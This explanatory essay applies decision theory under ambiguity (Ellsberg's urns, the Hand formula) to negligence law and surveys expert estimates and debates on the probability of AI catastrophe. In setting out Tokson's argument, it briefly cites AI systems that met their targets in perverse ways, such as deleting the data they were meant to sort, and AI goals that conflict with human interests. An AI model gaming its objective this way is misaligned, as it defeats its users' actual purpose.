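# Ambiguity aversion and unquantifiable risk in legal decision-making

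## Breach of duty and the Ellsberg experiment

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown probabilities and the same prizes. For example, if drawing a black ball wins a prize, many people would rather draw from an urn with fifty black and fifty red balls than from one with a hundred black and red balls in an unknown mix. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, brought this preference to wide notice in 1961. Legal scholars study it because courts and regulators must often judge a danger whose probability nobody knows. They disagree about whether an official in that position should share this aversion, correct for it as a bias, or base the decision on the worst credible case.

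The problem comes up in court most directly in negligence cases. A plaintiff must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Breach means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have. On most accounts, how much care that is depends partly on how likely the harm was.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A tug came to pull a barge out from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the lines holding the six barges, threw off another line that blocked the way, and went back aboard. The tug had backed off about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke adrift. The Anna C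 drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant, the bargee, had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

The companies responsible for the tug wanted the barge's owner to bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. The owner's duty, he wrote, was "a function of three variables": the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depended on whether

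B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm, or in a crowded harbor where crews are constantly shifting barges, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison." The court held only that, in a harbor busy with wartime traffic during short January days, the owner should have had a bargee aboard in working hours unless he had some excuse for being away. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking. It bore none of the damage from the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest the bargee made about the lines.

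Hand defined P as the probability that the barge would break away. A bargee could have prevented the sinking but, on the court's own findings, could not have changed that probability. Later writers usually define P by the effect of the precaution instead. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), defines it as the increase in the probability of harm when the precaution is missing. Under that definition, omitting the precaution is a breach when B is less than P times L.

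*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) gives the example of a railway whose coal-burning trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire in the neighboring fields, at an average loss of $200,000. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance of a fire to 30%. P is then 20 percentage points and P times L is $40,000, which is more than the arresters cost, so a railway that goes without them is in breach. Electrifying the tracks would prevent every fire, which is worth $100,000 a year, but would cost $200,000, so the railway is not in breach if it doesn't electrify.

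Dividing B by L gives the break-even probability, the value of P above which omitting the precaution is a breach. For the spark arresters, it is $35,000 divided by $200,000, or 17.5 percentage points. A court that knows B and L therefore doesn't need an exact P if it can tell whether P is above or below the break-even figure.

P also depends on what other people do. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, consider an accident with a 10% chance of happening and a loss of $1,000. The injurer could prevent it for $60, and the victim could halve its probability for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent, because the injurer's $60 would have reduced the expected loss by $100 and the victim's $40 would have reduced it by $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the injurer is not negligent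 for declining to spend $60.

### What juries decide by

The formula is more prominent in law schools than in trials. The nearest thing to an official version is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2010. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an open online casebook, reprints the Restatement's definition of negligence, which names three "primary factors" for judging whether someone took reasonable care: the "foreseeable likelihood" that the conduct will result in harm, the "foreseeable severity" of that harm, and the "burden of precautions" that would eliminate or reduce the risk. These are the variables in Hand's formula, but the definition doesn't include multiplying likelihood by severity.

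Jurors usually decide breach, but they seldom hear even that much. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, collected the model instructions of 48 states. Most define negligence through ordinary care and the conduct of a reasonably careful person. Only Louisiana's include a cost-benefit test, and the judge there may leave it out. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, sees a large gap between such instructions and the appellate cases, which he reads as typically treating negligence as a matter of costs and benefits.

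Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, doubts that appellate judges use the test either. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned it in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949 but never used it to settle a negligence question. In the last, *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand (1949) wrote that such formulas had little use except "to center attention" on whichever factor might be decisive. Some cases do have usable figures. In one that Jaeger describes, a company complained that its bank had checked only a sample of signatures for forgery. Inspecting every check would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and prevented little or no loss, and the bank won.

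Decision-makers who drop the formula still need P. Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss in plain language. Participants judged defendants more harshly when B was less than P times L, as the formula implies. They also judged them more harshly as P rose, whether or not B was less than P times L, and information about P and L kept this extra influence even when participants were told exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. Jaeger connects this to a Kantian view of negligence, on which it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people who have not accepted it. The strictest holders of that view ignore the cost of precautions, but they still have to know whether the risk was significant. Everyone in these experiments was told what P was, which a real jury may never learn.

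### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

Not knowing whether something will happen is different from not knowing how probable it is. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but knows the exact chance of each number. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921 and reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities. They can calculate them in advance, as in roulette, or estimate them with confidence from experience, as a railway with decades of records can estimate its yearly chance of a fire.

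Under ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty or deep uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but do not know their probabilities. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a law journal's issue on the subject, takes his first examples from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 named the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," Keynes wrote. Weisbach's next example is arsenic in drinking water. Nobody knows how the harm varies with the amount below a certain dose, and a study to measure this would need too many subjects, but the Environmental Protection Agency still has to set a limit.

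People often still know something about the probability. A toxicologist may know that the chance of an injury lies between 10% and 20%, but not where in that range. This is bounded ambiguity, and it comes in degrees. A range of 1.99% to 2% hardly differs from risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure ambiguity, in which nobody can give a range at all. For a court, the width of the range matters less than where the break-even probability falls. If the break-even probability is 5%, there is a breach wherever in the toxicologist's range the true figure lies, but if it is 15%, the question remains open.

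Ignorance is more severe than ambiguity because people cannot even list the possible outcomes. A manufacturer that has no idea what kinds of injury a new compound might cause cannot specify L, let alone P. Negligence law excludes some of these cases through its foreseeability requirement. New Hampshire's model instruction, in Kelley and Wendt's collection, tells jurors not to find a person negligent who could not reasonably have foreseen that their conduct would injure someone. An ambiguous danger can still meet this requirement, because a person can foresee a harm without having any idea how likely it is.

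### The two urns

One response to ambiguity is to deny that it should affect decisions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as though they had assigned a single probability to every event and picked the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this theory, a person has probabilities for the copper market in twenty years in the same sense that a roulette player has them for the wheel, and the person's choices will reveal them.

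Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that reveal no such probabilities. The simpler of his two examples uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. In Weisbach's retelling, the player wins $10 for drawing a black ball and chooses which urn to draw from. Many people choose the urn with the known mix. The player then chooses again with red as the winning color, and Ellsberg expected the same people to choose the known urn again.

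Each choice is easy to understand by itself, but making both is a problem. Let q be the probability the player assigns to drawing black from the unknown urn.

- Preferring the known urn when black wins means that 0.5 is greater than q.
- Preferring the known urn when red wins means that 0.5 is greater than 1 − q, so q is greater than 0.5.

No number satisfies both conditions. An ordinary dislike of gambling cannot explain these choices, because every bet offers the same prize and the player only has to pick the better chance of winning it. A suspicion that somebody put very few black balls in the unknown urn would explain the first choice, but the player should then prefer that urn when red wins.

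Ellsberg's other example uses only one urn and isolates the axiom at fault. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the other 60 are red or black in unknown proportions. The player chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Yellow ball | Red ball | Black ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Red | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
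| Yellow or black | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Red or black | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly choose "yellow" over "red" and then "red or black" over "yellow or black." Again, no probabilities fit both choices. The first choice implies that the probability of red is below 1/3. The second implies that the probability of "red or black," which is 2/3, is greater than 1/3 plus the probability of black, so the probability of black must also be below 1/3. But the probabilities of red and black must add up to 2/3, which is impossible if both are below 1/3.

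These choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom which holds that an event should not affect a choice between two options if both pay the same when it happens. Savage illustrated it with a man thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The man would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

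The possibility of drawing a black ball from the urn should not affect which bet someone prefers, because a black ball pays the same on both bets in each pair. It pays nothing on "yellow" or on "red," and it pays $100 on both "yellow or black" and "red or black." If the ball is not black, the second pair of bets pays exactly what the first pair does. Someone who prefers "yellow" to "red" should therefore prefer "yellow or black" to "red or black," but many people reverse their preference.

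As the table also shows, adding black to both bets raises the payoffs equally but moves the unknown odds from one bet to the other. "Red" has unknown odds, while "red or black" has odds of exactly 2/3 because the two unknown numbers always sum to sixty. A person who cares about knowing the odds therefore has a reason to switch, which Savage's axioms don't allow for.

Ellsberg put his bets to economists and statisticians, many of them experts in the theory, rather than running a laboratory study. He let them reconsider after seeing which axiom they had broken. Some changed their answers, but others kept them, including Savage himself "when last tested," according to the passage that Weisbach quotes. A few people consistently preferred the unknown odds, which also breaks the axioms. These responses are thin evidence of how the public behaves, but they show that the pattern can persist after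 an explanation, which a simple arithmetic error would not. Scholars still dispute whether this persistence makes the pattern rational.

### When nobody can say what P is

Someone who dislikes both of Ellsberg's urns can decline to play, but a court must decide whether there was a breach, and somebody bears a loss either way.

Suppose the spark arresters in Pandya's railway are an untried design. The engineers who testify agree that the arresters would cut the yearly chance of a fire by between 5 and 25 percentage points, and if pressed for one figure, they say 15. The break-even figure is still 17.5, which is within their range. The top of that range is only five times the bottom, whereas expert estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence differ by several orders of magnitude.

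The court could use the best guess, 15 points of a $200,000 loss. That makes the arresters worth $30,000, less than their $35,000 cost, and the railway wins. It could add something to the $30,000 because the true figure is unknown, and anything over $5,000 would turn the railway's omission into a breach. It could assume the worst credible figure, 25 points, which makes the arresters worth $50,000 and the breach plain. Or it could treat the risk as unproved. Under Colorado's model instruction, jurors must find for the defendant if the plaintiff has failed to prove any one element of the claim.

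## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the case against relying on them

Unlike the engineers in the railway case, people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe do not agree on a range, partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts whom the institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which at today's population would be over 800 million people. For a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical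 tasks by 2030, it was 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates. A court that wanted a single number would first have to decide which kind of progress to expect.

The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on an earlier round, lists a mixed panel of 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even a court that knew which expert to trust would face a good deal of ambiguity.

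The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, will happen by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, gave a median of 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. A negligence court is more likely to hear a case about a disaster of this size than about a larger one, because a lawsuit needs a surviving plaintiff and a working court.

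People who work on the danger full time tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question did not name AI as the cause, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Most people at such a summit had already decided that these dangers were worth devoting a career to, so the survey is better evidence of what that community believes than of what informed people in general believe.

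Some estimates are high even for the near future. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons development,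 was 21.5%.

These figures are compatible with the LEAP panel's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that a small change in the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The scale puts very different harms on the same level, and the researchers concede that lasting authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

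In the Hand formula, P is the amount by which a precaution would reduce the chance of harm. None of these numbers measures that, because most of the surveys asked only how likely the harm is. The Delphi study comes closest, because its experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations," in which only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. But that scenario assumes precautions across a whole society, and a defendant is usually one developer that left out one precaution. An estimate of the total danger does give a court an upper limit on P. If the chance of the harm was 1%, no precaution could have reduced it by more than one percentage point.

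### Two attempts to narrow the disagreement

To test whether argument would bring the estimates together, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were domain experts and superforecasters, made predictions, read each other's reasons and could earn money by persuading others. The institute defined AI catastrophe by the same 10% threshold that it used in 2026. The median domain expert gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

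The tournament also showed that wording can affect estimates. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee discussing the announcement said the size of this effect had surprised the team. The employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, which is plausible, but the effect could be much smaller for them and still matter.

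In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, in which 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. This time the participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

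Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But they disagreed about how soon AI will be far ahead of people in everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group cited the many species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived, while the skeptics cited how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The project looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would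 bring the two groups closer together, but one of the best it found would close only about 5% of the gap.

The estimates here also depended on how the event was defined. When the same two groups were asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, their medians were 1% and 32%. The gap was still 32-fold, compared with 250-fold under the other definition.

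Past accuracy does not clearly settle the matter. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

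This doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe, since a person can foresee fast progress and still misjudge its dangers. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-run danger. A court could not use these results to choose the 0.12% estimate over the 20% one, or the reverse.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

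The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop relying on such estimates. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They do not object to researchers making forecasts, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. But they argue that a government that acts on a probability has to justify it to the people its policy burdens, and they see only three ways to do that.

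The first method is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

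Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that wiped out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk of an AI catastrophe also depends on technological progress and how governments will respond to it, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

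The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." They cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

People often trust a judgment they cannot check because the person making it has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this reasoning with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is therefore 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would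 take for F's record to look better than G's.

G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The two differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, G loses on the order of ε on each of those events, or ε² averaged over all events. Luck makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), which must be smaller than ε² for the difference to be visible. So N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

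Those totals are so high partly because F and G predict different events. If both answered the same questions, luck on the questions where they agree would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still impractical, since the tournament had 172 questions and only some of them concerned rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These suspicions are reasonable, but other pressures may lower the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor decline in a footnote to consider those pressures, because the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on high estimates and so carry the burden of evidence.

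The argument against restrictions depends on a premise, stated early in the essay, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Without that premise, the statistical argument shows only that nobody knows the probability, which could also be a reason for governments to be more careful. In a comment, one reader asked what justified confidence in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, if the danger is so hard to estimate.

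Another comment pointed out that estimating how much a precaution would help requires knowing what would happen without it, a problem that matters even more for a court. That baseline is easy to describe for an asteroid, because nobody deflects it, but there is no obvious one for AI. A company that wants to sell a system already has reasons to make it do what its users ask, so some safety work happens anyway. A plaintiff trying to prove P would have to separate what the omitted precaution would have added from what that work already achieves.

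In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome for AI and say they have not tried to attach probabilities to it. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue for resilience again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), where their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. These measures are useful whether or not AI causes the attack, so justifying them doesn't require a probability of AI catastrophe.

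The 2026 essay also states the premise about freedom more carefully. In its version, precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification when it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A suit for damages does fairly well on this test because it usually follows an actual injury and goes through the ordinary courts. But a developer whose model a criminal had misused could still argue that it was not directly responsible for the harm.

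Kapoor and Narayanan take AI itself seriously. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and says that resilience, the most neglected defense, must become central.

### In defense of rough numbers

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered the 2024 essay within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024). He first objects to the essay's premise, arguing that reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many existing laws, so a government that followed the principle would have to repeal much of what it now enforces. He adds that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He thinks policymakers who face a real chance of catastrophe should choose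 the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis. A forecaster can break the catastrophe into three steps: somebody builds an AI more capable than humans, its goals turn out to conflict with human interests, and humanity then dies out. The forecaster can estimate the probability of each step from experience and multiply the three. The first estimate can draw on the many narrow tasks where machines already beat people. The second can draw on AI systems that have found perverse ways to meet their targets, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. The third can use the record of species driven out by more capable ones.

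This is a fair account of how people reach their estimates, but it does less to show that the estimates are reliable. Suppose each of the three steps has a probability between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.1% and multiplying the high ones gives 12.5%, so a fivefold range for each step becomes a 125-fold range for the result. The third step also relies on the comparison with extinct species, which the concerned participants in 2023 found persuasive, while the skeptics preferred other precedents. Tokson shows that there are reference classes to choose from, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection was that nobody can say which one is right.

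A staff member at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, defended the numbers on other grounds, arguing that people who refuse to give a probability still make claims about how likely things are. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible," and readers will differ about what "negligible" means. A number at least lets others see the disagreement and watch opinions change as news arrives. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the site gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By February 11, 2022, they had reached 70%, while some press commentators were still predicting no invasion, and Russia invaded on February 24.

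The example shows that a crowd's estimate can be informative when troops are gathering at a border and the outcome will be known within weeks. Evidence about AI catastrophe arrives more slowly, and people interpret it differently, as the 2023 project found. The point about vague words is stronger and applies to courts. A judge who calls a danger "remote" or "speculative" has also estimated its likelihood, but neither party can tell what the estimate is.

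### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the surveys collect the wrong kind of number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he gives the example of estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
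- Two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so if the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the probability is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the unseen sides. Someone who says "1/3" has assumed what is on them, and a listener cannot tell this from the number. Belief and Plausibility come from an established branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, whose best-known example is set in a courtroom. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses the defendant. The accusation supports guilt to degree 0.8. The other 0.2 does not support innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

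Lohn suggests asking experts about AI in the same way. Each expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The table shows the die and four answers that Lohn made up for illustration.

| Case | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
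|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen sides | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| A possible 2023 skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| A possible 2023 concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The second and third rows both give a probability of 0.25. One expert knows all there is to know and thinks a catastrophe is a matter of chance, like drawing a spade from a full deck. The other knows almost nothing, and what little evidence they have weighs three to one against a catastrophe. A survey that collected only probabilities would record the same answer from both.

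The last two rows show that the 250-fold gap of 2023 could exist between people with equal Belief in a catastrophe who disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked the participants, so it is unknown whether their Belief was equal. Lohn doubts that it was, because the groups' stated reasons suggest that the concerned participants saw more evidence for a catastrophe and the skeptics saw more against it.

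A court could compare Belief and Plausibility with the break-even probability, provided the experts' answers were about P rather than the catastrophe as a whole. There would be a breach if Belief was above the break-even probability and no breach if Plausibility was below it. With values like 0.001 and 0.997, though, nearly every break-even probability would fall between the two, so the method would describe the ambiguity better but rarely settle whether there was a breach.

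It has its own difficulties, as Lohn acknowledges. Experts have less practice with these questions than with probabilities, and they are still putting numbers on something that may be unknowable. Combining several experts' answers is harder still. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the rule the analyst uses. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be the lowest and highest possible values of the probability.

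### Harms that nobody has listed

Everyone knows what a star is in Lohn's die example, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with the most advanced AI, analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want, which makes the problem one of ignorance rather than ambiguity. A new drug may damage the liver with unknown probability, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does. Nobody has a comparable catalog of possible harms for AI.

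Records of past harm are a poor substitute. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem," the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. They start from a standard insurance model in which total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of loss events so far and each Z is the size of one loss. An analyst who fits this model only to history in effect gives a frequency of zero to every kind of event that has not happened yet.

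They take their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, and a light wind is blowing from the southwest. No such attack has happened, but with that much detail an insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings in the path of the dust.

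Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, repeatedly. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost while monitoring real events. The agency would combine their figures into an updated estimate of the risk, publish it with the story, and then write another. In one of their own stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients and spreads it through the New York subway. Each round gets people to imagine an event they had not considered. It can also calm people, because underwriters may give a frightening story a very low probability once they see all the steps it requires.

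In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were mainly asked for the size of the loss. If underwriters are asked for the probability as well, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies again, since underwriters have no records of AI catastrophes either. The method looks more useful for estimating L, and it could also affect the foreseeability requirement. A developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack if an agency had published a description of it two years earlier, however uncertain its probability.

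### Finding the danger unproved

A court could decide that none of this evidence is good enough and that the plaintiff has failed to prove the danger. Under an instruction like Colorado's, the defendant would then win. Suppose a developer left out a $1 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss, so the break-even probability is one in 100,000. The developer would win just as if the court had found that the safeguard made no difference. In practice, the court would be treating an unproved P as zero, so the developer would win even if the safeguard had cost only $1,000.

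A probability of zero is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Even the skeptics of 2023 ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, which would be a far greater loss than $100 billion. If they were right, a plaintiff would only have to show that the safeguard would have removed more than one part in 120 of that danger. That might be impossible to show for one developer and one safeguard, but the plaintiff would then lose for lack of evidence about the safeguard, not because experts disagree about the danger. In Lohn's terms, a court that rules against the plaintiff because of that disagreement treats all of the ignorance as certainty that there will be no catastrophe.

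There may be good reasons for a court to set P at zero. One is Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that people who want to limit what others may do should have to prove their case, if that premise extends from governments to courts. It extends imperfectly, because they allow that forecasts may help companies, and breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done. People living near a danger also have an interest in freedom, and on the Kantian view of negligence it is wrong to impose a significant risk on them without their consent. A court that sets P at zero decides that these people, rather than the developer, should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

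## The case for a single best estimate

A court that finds a danger unproved acts as if its probability were zero, and a court that finds a breach acts as if the probability were above the break-even level. Supporters of a single best estimate conclude that officials cannot avoid taking a position on the probability, so they should take it openly. They want a court or agency to weigh the evidence, settle on one figure and compare it with the break-even probability. They consider it an error to count an unknown probability against an option.

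### Acting as if

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that we can treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," even if they decline to give a probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives the example of New Yorkers who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow. They still take the subway to work, which they would surely not do if they thought an attack was at all likely.

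Phillips-Robins applies the argument to federal agencies, which usually have to compare the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. Some economists think this is impossible for catastrophes. John Kay and Mervyn King have written that it is misleading to describe pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities, and that people can talk about them only in stories. Phillips-Robins replies that an agency has to pick some policy, even if that is to do nothing, and that any choice is a bet that the benefits will exceed the costs. Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, and that agencies should use numbers as far as they can.

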